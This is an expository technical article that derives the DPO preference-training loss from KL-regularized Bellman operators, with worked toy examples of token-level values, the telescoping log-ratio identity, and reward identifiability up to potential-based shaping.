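# Which objective a direct preference method optimizes: an analysis with regularized Bellman operators

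## Preference data, the penalized reward objective, and text generation as a decision process

Direct preference methods train a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a judge preferred one of the two. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), sampling one, and repeating. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of text and then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Preference training usually follows, partly because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

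In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model that scores each answer, then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. A direct preference method skips the reward model and trains the language model with a contrastive loss, which shrinks as the probability of the better answer in each pair rises relative to that of the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known of these methods, DPO.

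DPO soon became a standard stage in open training recipes, including those for Llama 3, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. It has since become less common at the frontier. In Interconnects' 2026 podcast *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers dated the change to DeepSeek R1, the January 2025 reasoning model whose developers relied mainly on large-scale reinforcement learning. He said that basically every leading recipe after that, except Olmo 3's, dropped DPO. Other developers still use it. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes applying DPO to models with 8 and 32 billion parameters.

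Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from a reward-maximization problem, although the loss contains no explicit reward. Under certain assumptions, a policy that minimizes the loss is therefore the best policy for some reward. Identifying that reward, and the sense in which the policy is best, requires a little statistics and some theory of sequential decisions.

### From preference pairs to a reward

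Each item of preference data contains a prompt x, a preferred completion y⁺ and a rejected completion y⁻, where a completion is the whole answer. One dataset in the original DPO experiments held 170,000 dialogues between a person and an assistant, each ending in two model-written responses and a label for the one a human preferred. The label does not record how much better that response was.

Getting from labels to scores requires an assumption about how judges choose. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams from match results, assumes that every completion has a sequence reward R(x,y), a single number, and that

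P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(R(x,y₁) − R(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two completions with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward completion a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. The size of the gap is therefore determined by how often judges disagree. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent some patterns of preference. If judges mostly prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no rewards fit, because A's reward would have to exceed B's, B's would have to exceed C's, and C's would have to exceed A's.

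To fit a reward model, developers choose R to minimize −ln σ(R(x,y⁺) − R(x,y⁻)), averaged over the pairs. This loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every completion of one prompt leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. The data therefore identify the reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt, as Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) note in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. The DPO derivation relies on this ambiguity.

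### The best policy under a penalty

The next step goes from a reward to a policy, which is the model regarded as a probability distribution π(y|x) over completions. Simply maximizing expected reward would be risky. A learned reward model is accurate only near the kind of text in its training data, and an unrestrained policy may collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. RLHF therefore maximizes a compromise:

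J(π) = E[R(x,y)] − β KL(π, π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, the model before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio ln π(y|x) − ln π_ref(y|x) over completions y sampled from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves away from π_ref. The weight β controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

This problem has an exact solution. For a given reward, define

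π_R(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x), the partition function, is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β) over all completions and makes the probabilities add to one. Solving this definition for R and substituting the result into the objective gives, for each prompt,

J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β KL(π, π_R).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_R, so π_R is the best policy.

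A small example shows the trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the reference policy. Suppose the prompt is "Is 9 a prime number?", the only possible completions are "Yes" and "No", and the reference policy gives them probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Let the reward be 0 for "Yes" and 1 for "No". The best policy answers "No" 40% of the time with β = 1, 65% with β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% with β = 0.1. At β = 1 it still gives the worse answer more often than not, because the reference policy gives that answer a high probability and the penalty for departing from the reference is large.

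Z(x) is a sum over all possible completions, so it is easy to compute when there are only two. For real text it is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 completions of 100 tokens. RLHF avoids computing the sum by sampling from the model and improving it step by step, while DPO uses an objective that doesn't contain the sum.

### The DPO loss in three lines

Take logarithms in the formula for the best policy and solve for the reward:

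R(x,y) = β ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x).

Subtract this expression for the rejected completion from the one for the preferred completion. Both contain the same β ln Z(x), since both answer the same prompt, and it cancels:

R(x,y⁺) − R(x,y⁻) = β ln[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β ln[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)].

Put this gap into the loss for fitting a Bradley-Terry reward:

loss = −ln σ( β ln[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β ln[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] ).

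This is the DPO loss, which can be computed from the probabilities that two language models assign to two known texts. The same derivation with other outer functions in place of −ln σ gives the related losses IPO and SLiC-HF.

In the toy case with β = 1, the best policy has log-ratios of 0.705 for "No" and −0.295 for "Yes". Their difference is 1, which equals the reward gap and confirms the algebra. The policy favors "Yes" by 60 to 40 in raw probability, but it has moved toward "No" relative to the reference, and the loss uses this relative comparison. According to *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the preference decision implicit in DPO compares policy-to-reference ratios and ignores which completion the policy makes more probable.

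Rafailov and colleagues proved that writing the reward as a log-ratio does not restrict which rewards DPO can represent, provided the reference policy gives every completion some probability. Subtracting β ln Z(x) from any reward yields an equivalent reward, with the same preference probabilities and the same best policy. This new reward equals β times the log-ratio of some policy. In the example, the rewards 0 and 1 become −0.295 and 0.705. Each family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of this form.

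The gradient of the loss pushes the log-probability of the preferred completion up and that of the rejected one down. Both pushes get more weight the more wrongly the model's implied rewards rank the pair. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so all log-ratios are zero and every pair has weight one half. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting, the model could degenerate. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, the preferred completion can still become less probable as long as the rejected one falls further. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) observed that when they applied DPO after supervised fine-tuning, the log-ratios of both completions fell while the gap between them grew.

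In the 2023 paper, Rafailov and colleagues also compared DPO with reinforcement learning on the objective itself. They used a task with a known reward, the score a sentiment classifier gave to GPT-2-large's continuations of film reviews. Across 22 training runs of several methods, they recorded each policy's reward and its divergence from the reference. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with a version of PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, that trained on the true classifier scores. This is decent evidence that minimizing the loss optimizes the intended trade-off in practice, but weaker evidence that training reaches π_R, since a policy can outperform the others tested and still fall short of the optimum.

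### Text generation as a decision process

A model generates a completion one token at a time, though so far we have treated the completion as a single object with a single probability. Such a process is usually described as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward for each action.

The 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues describes the version of the decision process that fits language models. A state s is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action a is a token. The transition appends the token to the state, so if the state is "Is 9 a prime number?" and the action is "No", the next state is the question followed by "No". This transition is deterministic, so the only randomness is in the choice of token. An end-of-sequence token terminates the process, and no reward follows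 it. Only one sequence of tokens leads from the prompt to any given state, so the possible completions form a tree.

A policy now gives probabilities π(a|s) for the next token in every state. In the example, the reference policy assigns probability 0.8 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", and then always ends the text. The probability of a completion is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratio of a completion is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios.

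Each action has a token reward r(s,a), and the return is the sum of these rewards over a completion. In ordinary RLHF, the token rewards are zero until the end token, whose reward is the full sequence reward R(x,y). "No" followed by the end token has a return of 0 + 1 = 1. The value of a state is the expected return from that point on. Ignoring the penalty for now, the value of the reference policy at the prompt is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

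An operator is a map that takes one function and produces another, such as "halve every value and add one". A fixed point is a function that the operator leaves unchanged. For halving and adding one, it is the function equal to 2 everywhere. The Bellman operator of a policy takes a guess v at the value of every state and produces a revised guess, in which a state is worth its expected immediate reward plus the guessed value of the state that follows:

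(B_π v)(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + v(s′) ], where s′ is s followed by a.

Suppose the guess starts at zero everywhere. Applying the operator once raises the value of "Is 9 a prime number? No" to 1, because the end token earns 1 there. The prompt's value stays at zero until the second application, which raises it to 0.2. A third application changes nothing, so the guess has reached the fixed point, which is the value function.

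The penalty fits into the same scheme. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, studied Bellman operators that subtract a convex penalty on the policy in each state. With the penalty of RLHF the operator becomes

(B_π,β v)(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + v(s′) ] − β KL(π(·|s), π_ref(·|s)).

At β = 1, the reference policy's value at the prompt is still 0.2, since its penalty is zero. A policy that always answers "No" gets the full reward of 1, but its penalty is ln 5, about 1.61, so its value is −0.61. The 60–40 policy from the closed-form solution has the highest value of any policy, 0.30.

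Maximizing over policies in each state gives the regularized Bellman optimality operator, whose fixed point is the value function of the best policy. Geist and colleagues proved that this fixed point exists and that both it and the best policy are unique. Their proof uses a discount factor below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. RLHF typically has no discount, but text with a maximum length does not need one, because the values can be computed backward from the final token.

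### One decision or many

The original DPO derivation treats the choice of a completion as one decision, known in reinforcement learning as a bandit problem, with each completion as an arm. RLHF is a hybrid because, as Rafailov and colleagues observed in the 2024 paper, developers fit its reward model to whole completions but then train the policy with an algorithm that uses token-level values.

The distinction does not affect the computation of the DPO loss, because a completion's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios either way. It does affect how the individual terms are interpreted. Suppose a rejected answer runs to 200 tokens and contains one false sentence. The label applies to the whole answer, and the loss depends only on the total. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, object that uniform summation implicitly treats all tokens as contributing equally to the preference,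 and they introduce changing token weights to correct this. The 2024 paper interprets DPO more favorably, arguing that the model's token log-ratios already amount to a token-level reward that can single out the faulty words. The two positions are closer than they sound, because equally weighted terms can still differ in size, and training can put most of a completion's log-ratio on a few tokens. The loss alone does not guarantee that those are the right tokens.

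Another difficulty is that the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so it depends on the completion's length. If a policy raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01 relative to the reference, a 100-token completion gains a log-ratio of 1 and a 1,000-token completion gains 10. Supervised fine-tuning normally averages the error over tokens, and *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2024) pointed out the mismatch. LLM-jp-4 was trained with summed log-probabilities and β = 0.5, whereas *Olmo 3* (2025) averaged them over length and used β = 5. The two values of β are on different scales. In a 1,000-token completion, each token's log-ratio has a weight of 0.5 in the first loss and 0.005 in the second.

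To say what either loss optimizes, we need to know which reward it fits to the preferences and which policy the operator assigns to that reward. Fitting the reward is a statistical problem that depends on the data and the assumed link between reward gaps and choices, while the policy assigned to a given reward does not depend on the preference data. In the toy case, with the same judges and labels, a reward gap of 1 leads to "No" 40% of the time under one penalty and 65% under another. The reference policy and the trained 60–40 policy are also not enough to recover the reward gap, because a gap of 1 with β = 1 and a gap of 0.5 with β = 0.5 produce the same policy. A trained model therefore has an implicit reward only relative to a choice of operator.

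## Solving for the best policy with the regularized Bellman operator

The closed-form solution π_R treats each completion as one choice. The regularized Bellman optimality operator finds the best policy one token at a time and also gives a value to every partial completion.

### The best penalized score in one state

Take a single state s, and suppose we already know the value V(s′) of every state that can follow it. Each token a then has an action value

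Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ V(s′),

where the discount factor γ is 1 in ordinary RLHF. A policy that chooses tokens with probabilities π(a|s) earns the average of these action values, minus a penalty Ω(π(·|s)) that depends on the probabilities. Geist and colleagues allow any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upward at least as sharply as some parabola in every direction. The optimality operator chooses the best probabilities in each state:

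(B_* v)(s) = max_π { Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a) − Ω(π(·|s)) } = Ω*(Q(s,·)), with the guess v in place of V inside Q.

The function Ω* is the convex conjugate of Ω. It takes a list of action values and returns the highest penalized score that any policy can earn from that list. Without a penalty, it would be the ordinary maximum. Mensch and Blondel (2018) use the same construction in *Differentiable Dynamic Programming for Structured Prediction and Attention*, where they call it a smoothed max operator.

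The gradient of the conjugate Ω* is the best policy, meaning that the derivative of Ω* with respect to Q(s,a) equals the probability that the best policy gives to a. If the action value of one token a rises by a tiny amount ε and the policy stays the same, its score rises by π(a|s)ε. Adjusting the policy changes the score only by something of order ε², because the policy already had the highest score. For the prompt "Is 9 a prime number?" with β = 1, the best score is 0.2954 and the best policy answers "No" with probability 0.405. Raising the reward for "No" from 1 to 1.01 raises the best score by 0.00406, which is 0.406 per unit of reward.

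Strong convexity also makes the optimal policy unique. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020) point out in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several policies may be optimal when there is no penalty. For example, if "Yes" and "No" both earn a reward of 1, any mixture of them is optimal without a penalty, but only the reference policy is optimal under a KL penalty. This matters when inferring a reward from behavior, because without a penalty a constant reward is consistent with every policy.

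### The KL penalty and the size of β

For the penalty of RLHF, Ω(π(·|s)) = β KL(π(·|s), π_ref(·|s)), the maximum has a closed form. The algebra is the same as for whole completions, with tokens in their place and Q in place of R. With no discount it gives

V(s) = β ln Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp((r(s,a) + V(s′))/β), with V = 0 after the last token,

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β).

The best policy therefore makes a token more likely than the reference does exactly when the token's advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), is positive.

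These equations predate their use on language models. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced the version with a uniform reference as "mellowmax" and noted that it also follows from earlier work on policies with a KL penalty. *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025), which Geist co-wrote, stated the equations for text with a general reference policy and proved that the resulting policy is the unique optimum.

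The value V(s) lies between the average of the action values under the reference policy and their maximum. As β goes to infinity, V(s) tends to the average and the best policy tends to the reference. As β goes to zero, V(s) tends to the maximum and the best policy puts all its probability on the best token, or splits it among tied tokens in proportion to their reference probabilities. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) gives the same two limits for mellowmax. In the prime-number example, where the average is 0.2 and the maximum is 1, the change looks like this:

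| β | Value of the prompt | Probability of "No" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.208 | 0.216 |
| 1 | 0.295 | 0.405 |
| 0.5 | 0.412 | 0.649 |
| 0.1 | 0.839 | 0.9998 |
| 0.01 | 0.984 | 1.0000 |

How small β must be to get close to the maximum depends on the reference policy. Always choosing token a has a penalty of β ln(1/π_ref(a|s)), which is 13.8β for a token with a reference probability of one in a million. Suppose such a token has a reward of 1 and every other token has a reward of 0. The best policy chooses it 2.2% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05. A value of β that has little effect on the choice between common tokens can therefore still make the policy unlikely to choose a rare one.

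Papers define Q differently. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues add β ln π_ref(a|s) to it, so that the best policy is proportional to exp(Q/β). This changes neither V nor the policy. Clavier and colleagues make an equivalent change so that, after training, developers can sample from the new model without also running the reference model. The equations above leave the term out, so Q measures the reward that follows a token and does not depend on how likely the reference model was to choose that token.

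### Why bounded text needs no discount

Geist and colleagues prove that the operator has exactly one fixed point. Their proof needs a discount because it relies on the operator being a contraction, which means that each application brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed factor.

Suppose that two guesses v₁ and v₂ differ by at most d in any state. If we apply the operator of one fixed policy to both and subtract the results, the immediate rewards and the penalty cancel. This leaves γ times an average of the differences between v₁ and v₂, which is at most γd. The optimality operator needs one more step, because the best policy for v₁ may differ from the best policy for v₂. In a state where v₁ leads to the higher result, we can use the best policy for v₁ with both guesses. This leaves the higher result unchanged and can only lower the other one, so the gap cannot shrink,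 and it is still at most γd because both results now use the same policy.

With γ = 0.9, ten applications shrink any initial disagreement to at most 35% of its size, so repeated application converges to the same fixed point from every starting guess. With γ = 1, we can conclude only that disagreements do not grow. This property, called non-expansion, does not guarantee that a fixed point exists or is unique. For example, suppose a state has one action, which leads back to the same state. Every number is a fixed point if the action earns 0, but none is if it earns 1, because each application adds 1. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) treats an undiscounted operator with a penalty for deviating from a baseline policy. Its convergence argument combines non-expansion with other facts, including that every policy in the iteration gives each action a positive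 probability.

Text has no such loops, since every token makes the state longer. If completions also have a maximum length, the values follow by backward induction. Clavier and colleagues start at states where only one more token fits. There is no future value there, so Q is the immediate reward and the formula for V applies directly. These values determine Q one token earlier, which determines V there, and so on back to the prompt. Each step has exactly one solution, so the full set of values is unique. Clavier and colleagues remark that their proof doesn't use contraction and that γ = 1 is therefore safe. Applying the operator repeatedly from any starting guess would give the same values, in at most as many applications as the maximum length.

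The equation needs the condition V = 0 after the last token to fix the additive constant in its solution. Adding a constant c to every action value adds c to the best penalized score and leaves the best policy unchanged. So with γ = 1, if v solved the equation without this condition, v + c would too.

With a length limit, the best action normally depends on how many steps remain. A policy for text does not need the time step as a separate input, because the state contains all the tokens so far and therefore their number.

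Backward induction proves that the solution exists, but computing it this way isn't feasible for a real model. The sum in each state covers only the vocabulary, which is manageable, but the number of states grows exponentially with length. Dynamic programming often avoids this problem when different paths meet at the same state. Mensch and Blondel consider graphs of that kind, where the work is proportional to the number of edges and there can be exponentially more paths than edges. This doesn't help with the tree of possible texts, because it has at least as many edges as completions.

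### A two-token tree

A tree with four completions is small enough to solve by hand. The first token after the prompt x is a or b, the second is c or d, and then the text ends. The reference policy gives each option probability 0.5 at both steps. The completion "ac" receives a reward of 1 on its final token, the other three completions receive 0, and β = 1.

Start with the second token. After a, the action values of c and d are 1 and 0, so

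V(a) = ln(0.5e¹ + 0.5e⁰) = ln 1.859 = 0.620.

After b, both action values are 0 and V(b) = 0. Now move back to the prompt. The first token earns nothing by itself, so the action values of a and b are V(a) and V(b), and

V(x) = ln(0.5e^0.620 + 0.5e⁰) = ln 1.430 = 0.357.

The policy follows from these values:

π(a|x) = 0.5 exp(0.620 − 0.357) = 0.650,

π(c|a) = 0.5 exp(1 − 0.620) = 0.731.

The best policy assigns more probability to a than to b, even though neither token earns an immediate reward, because a makes the reward reachable. The probability of "ac" is 0.650 × 0.731 = 0.475.

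For comparison, the sequence-level formula for π_R starts from a reference probability of 0.25 for each completion. The partition function is Z(x) = 0.25e + 0.75 = 1.430, so the formula gives "ac" a probability of 0.25e/1.430 = 0.475. The other completions agree too:

| Completion | Reward | Product of token probabilities | Sequence-level formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ac | 1 | 0.650 × 0.731 = 0.475 | 0.475 |
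| ad | 0 | 0.650 × 0.269 = 0.175 | 0.175 |
| bc | 0 | 0.350 × 0.500 = 0.175 | 0.175 |
| bd | 0 | 0.350 × 0.500 = 0.175 | 0.175 |

The three completions without reward are equally likely, as they were under the reference. The token-level policy chooses a more often than b but then chooses d less often than c, and these two changes cancel exactly for "ad".

### Why the token and sequence levels agree

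The agreement comes from the chain rule for KL divergence. Averaging a completion's log-ratio, token by token, over completions sampled from π gives

KL(π(·|x), π_ref(·|x)) = E_π[ Σ_t KL(π(·|s_t), π_ref(·|s_t)) ],

where the sum runs over the states s_t that the completion passes through. In the tree, the divergence at the first token is 0.046. After a it is 0.111, and the policy reaches that state 65% of the time, which contributes 0.072. After b it is zero. The total, 0.118, is the divergence between the two distributions over whole completions. Subtracting it from the expected reward of 0.475 gives 0.357, which is V(x).

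Penalizing each token is therefore equivalent to penalizing the completion, provided both penalties use the same β and there is no discount. The rewards also add up to the same return. Every distribution over completions corresponds to a set of next-token probabilities, so the two problems have the same candidate policies, objective, and solution.

We can also see this directly in the formula for V. Dividing by β and taking exponentials turns it into

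exp(V(s)/β) = Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/β) exp(V(s′)/β).

The right-hand side is a plain average under the reference policy. Substituting the same formula for V(s′) repeatedly until the end of the text gives the value of the prompt, V(x) = β ln E_ref[exp(R(x,y)/β)] = β ln Z(x), where E_ref averages over completions from the reference policy and Z(x) is the partition function. When the token probabilities are multiplied, each intermediate value appears in the exponent once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. The product is then π_ref(y|x) exp((R(x,y) − V(x))/β), which is the sequence-level solution.

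The same formula holds from any prefix onward. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to learn action values without a Bellman recursion. They complete partial answers with the reference model, record the rewards, and train a second network to predict the distribution of those rewards. That distribution doesn't depend on β, so one network can supply the policy for many values of β. In their experiments, a 1-billion-parameter value network guided a 70-billion-parameter language model.

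Zhou and colleagues contrast this with two earlier methods, CD and VAS, which guide the reference model by the average reward it would go on to receive. In the tree, that average is 0.5 after token a, so these methods would choose it first 62% of the time instead of 65%. The error can be much larger. Suppose that after one token the reference model receives a reward of 10 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, while after another it always receives 1. Both averages are 1, but at β = 1 the penalized values are 7.70 and 1, because a policy that chooses the first token can steer later tokens toward the reward of 10. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they achieved higher accuracy than the earlier methods with a smaller divergence from the reference model.

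Their formula assumes that transitions are deterministic, as they are when the model writes every token. The policy can't change the probabilities of a user's reply or a tool's output that comes in the middle of the text. Suppose token a in the tree led to a fair coin toss, with a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The action value of a would be the plain average, 0.5, instead of 0.620. A sequence-level formula that treated the coin toss as part of the completion would wrongly make heads more likely.

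The agreement also depends on the form of the penalty. Mensch and Blondel considered penalties that apply one fixed function to each probability and sum the results. They proved that smoothing each step matches smoothing over whole paths on every graph only if the penalty is a multiple of negative entropy. A KL penalty toward a non-uniform reference is outside that class, but the chain rule shows that the agreement holds for it too. If the penalty is half the sum of squared probabilities, for example, the best policy in the tree gives "ac" a probability of 0.875 when the penalty applies to each token and 1 when it applies to whole completions.

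## Reading a reward and value function back from a trained policy

DPO training produces a policy but no explicit reward or value function. We can still work out what the policy is optimal for by solving the fixed-point equations backward from the token probabilities of the trained policy and the reference policy.

### Inverting the fixed point

Under the KL penalty, the best policy satisfies π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β). Dividing by π_ref(a|s), taking logarithms and substituting Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′) gives

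β ln[π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = Q(s,a) − V(s) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s).

So β times a token's log-ratio is the token's advantage, which is its immediate reward plus the change in value it causes. These two parts can be very different. In the prime-number example with β = 1, the reward of 1 arrives with the end token, after "No". But the end token's log-ratio is zero, because the value drops from 1 to 0 at the same moment. The token "No" has no immediate reward, but its log-ratio is 0.705 because it raises the value from 0.295 to 1.

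Now add up the log-ratios over a whole completion. The intermediate values cancel, as before, and V is zero after the last token, so only the value of the prompt is left:

β Σ_t ln[π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)] = R(x,y) − V(x).

In the two-token tree, where "ac" has a reward of 1 and the other three completions have 0, the log-ratios along "ac" are 0.263 and 0.380. They add up to 0.643, which is 1 − 0.357. The log-ratios along each other completion add up to −0.357.

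A completion's log-ratio is therefore positive only if its reward exceeds V(x), which is never below the reference policy's average reward. In the tree, that average is 0.25 and V(x) is 0.357, so the log-ratio averaged over the reference policy's completions is −0.107. Rafailov and colleagues use the general version of this result to explain why preferred completions often become less probable during DPO. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred completions first, so those completions resemble the reference policy's own samples, whose average log-ratio must be negative once the trained policy differs from the reference policy.

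### The DPO loss from token rewards

In their 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues used the inversion to derive DPO without treating a completion as a single choice. They start from a Bradley-Terry model in which each completion's score is the sum of its token rewards:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( Σ_t r(s_t⁺,a_t⁺) − Σ_t r(s_t⁻,a_t⁻) ).

By the telescoping identity, each sum equals β times the completion's log-ratio plus V(x). Both completions answer the same prompt, so V(x) cancels, and the preference probability is σ of the difference between the two β-scaled log-ratios. The negative log of this probability is the DPO loss. V(x) equals β ln Z(x), the term that cancels in the original derivation. For "ac" against "bd", the difference is 0.643 − (−0.357) = 1, so the model predicts that judges prefer "ac" 73% of the time.

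The cancellation requires a shared prompt, and the telescoping requires both completions to run to the end. If we cut the texts after one token, the difference between the log-ratios of a and b is 0.620. Neither token has a reward, so this is the difference in value between the two unfinished texts.

The derivation depends on a lemma that, for fixed β and π_ref, token reward functions and optimal Q-functions correspond one-to-one. Given Q, the formula for V gives the value of every state, and the reward is then r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s′). Conversely, two different token reward functions cannot have the same Q. At a state and action where they differ but all later rewards agree, V(s′) is the same for both, so Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′) must differ. This argument works because a text never returns to an earlier state.

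A policy depends only on Q − V, so many Q-functions give the same policy, and each has its own token reward. The lemma therefore does not pair each policy with a unique reward.

### Earlier uses of the identity

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved the identity for an entropy penalty, which equals a KL penalty toward a uniform reference apart from a constant per step. They emphasized that the identity holds along any sequence of actions, whoever chose them. DPO depends on this because the completions in a preference dataset often come from people or other models. Without a penalty, the identity fails because the best policy gives every inferior action a probability of zero, so an action's log-probability doesn't show how inferior it is. Nachum and colleagues trained a policy and a value function by minimizing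 the squared violation of the identity, and in one variant a single network supplied both.

They also proved the converse, that a policy and a function V satisfying the identity for every state and action must be the optimal policy and its value function. For text, this follows from solving the identity for π(a|s) and requiring the probabilities in each state to sum to one, which gives the optimality equation for V. That equation has only one solution.

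Any policy π that gives positive probability to the same tokens as the reference is optimal for infinitely many token rewards. For any function V that is zero after the last token, we can define r(s,a) = β ln[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] + V(s) − V(s′). The identity then holds by construction, so by the converse π is optimal for r. Each choice of V gives a different r.

Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's demonstrations, had already used the inverse direction. In *IQ-Learn*, Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) defined an inverse soft Bellman operator, which computes a reward from a Q-function by subtracting the discounted value of the next state. They proved that this map is one-to-one for a fixed policy. Earlier methods alternated between guessing a reward and solving for its best policy. With the inverse operator, a program can search over Q-functions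 alone, since each one determines both a reward and a policy. The proof assumes a discount factor below 1, so Rafailov and colleagues needed a separate argument for text generation without discounting.

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, first fitted a policy to demonstrations with supervised learning. They used its log-ratio to a prior policy as a reward, which they called "coherent" because the fitted policy is optimal for it, and then improved the policy with reinforcement learning on that reward. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) adapts the method to larger policies and harder tasks. DPO omits the reinforcement learning stage. It fits the log-ratio to preferences, so the policy is already optimal for the fitted reward when training ends.

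Watson and colleagues also required the reward to be positive for demonstrated actions, negative for other actions in the same states, and zero in states unlike any in the demonstrations. DPO has no such requirement. To meet it, the policy must return to the prior outside the data, so they designed network architectures that make it do so. An ordinary language model has no such mechanism, and in contexts far from the preference data, its log-ratios may mostly reflect how training on that data happened to generalize.

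### What preferences determine

Preferences determine the sequence reward R up to a constant for each prompt. They constrain token rewards less, because only the sum of those rewards over a completion affects the preference probabilities.

The remaining freedom has a standard form. Potential-based shaping adds to each token reward the change in some function Φ of the state:

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ = 0 after the last token.

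Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced this transformation, with a discount factor in front of Φ(s′), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They wanted to give a learning system intermediate rewards as hints without changing which behavior was best. They proved that the transformation always preserves the optimal policy. They also found that it is the only change, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, that does so without further assumptions about the decision process.

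In the proof for text with a KL penalty, if V solves the optimality equation for r, then V − Φ solves it for r′. The action value of every token in state s falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the advantages and the policy stay the same. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same shift for the unpenalized case. With the penalty, however, multiplying the reward by a positive constant can change the best policy. Doubling every reward has the same effect on that policy as halving β.

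In the tree of possible texts, any two token rewards that predict the same preferences differ only by shaping. Suppose r and r′ are two such rewards. Their returns must differ by the same constant c for every completion of the prompt. For each state s, let Φ(s) be the sum of r′ − r along the path from the prompt to s, minus c. Only one path leads to s, so Φ is well defined. Φ is zero at the end of every completion, and r′ − r equals Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for every token, so r′ is a shaped version of r.

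Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the ambiguity for general decision processes and many kinds of data. Three of their results apply here:

- Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole trajectories determine the reward up to potential-based shaping, apart from the rewards of transitions that can never occur. Their comparisons may begin in different initial states, so Φ must have the same value in all of those states. DPO pairs always share a prompt, so Φ(x) can vary from one prompt to the next.
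- The optimal policy under an entropy penalty determines the reward up to shaping too, when transitions are deterministic.
- Comparisons of arbitrary fragments determine the reward of every possible transition, because a judge can compare a single step with no step at all.

The first two results explain how DPO can find the right policy without finding the right token reward. Preference data can't distinguish between some token rewards, but those rewards all lead to the same policy. The third result suggests a way to remove this ambiguity, but it would be hard to apply to text. Judges would have to score a fragment only by the reward earned inside it and ignore what it makes possible later, but people who read half an answer probably judge it partly by how they expect it to continue.

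These results assume unlimited data and judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Skalse and colleagues point out that if judges always chose the completion with the higher reward, the comparisons would reveal only the order of the rewards, not their scale. In the tree, "ac" would win every comparison whether its reward was 1 or 100, even though the best policies for those two rewards are very different.

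Demonstrations do not determine a unique reward either. Garg and colleagues obtain one by adding a penalty on the reward function. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the part of their objective that fits the data does not change when we shift Q by any bounded function of the state. Identifying one reward therefore requires an extra convention, such as fixing the reward of an "anchor" action. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions. It also shows that a change to the reward preserves the optimal policy exactly when no action that policy takes has an advantage under the change, treated as a reward.

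### Two readings of the same log-ratios

A later theorem in the 2024 paper restates this ambiguity as a strength of DPO. For any token reward, there is a policy whose log-ratios, multiplied by β, form a token reward with the same preference probabilities and optimal policy. Setting the potential Φ to the value function V gives this reward, r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s), which is the advantage. As with sequence rewards, each family of equivalent token rewards contains only one member of this form.

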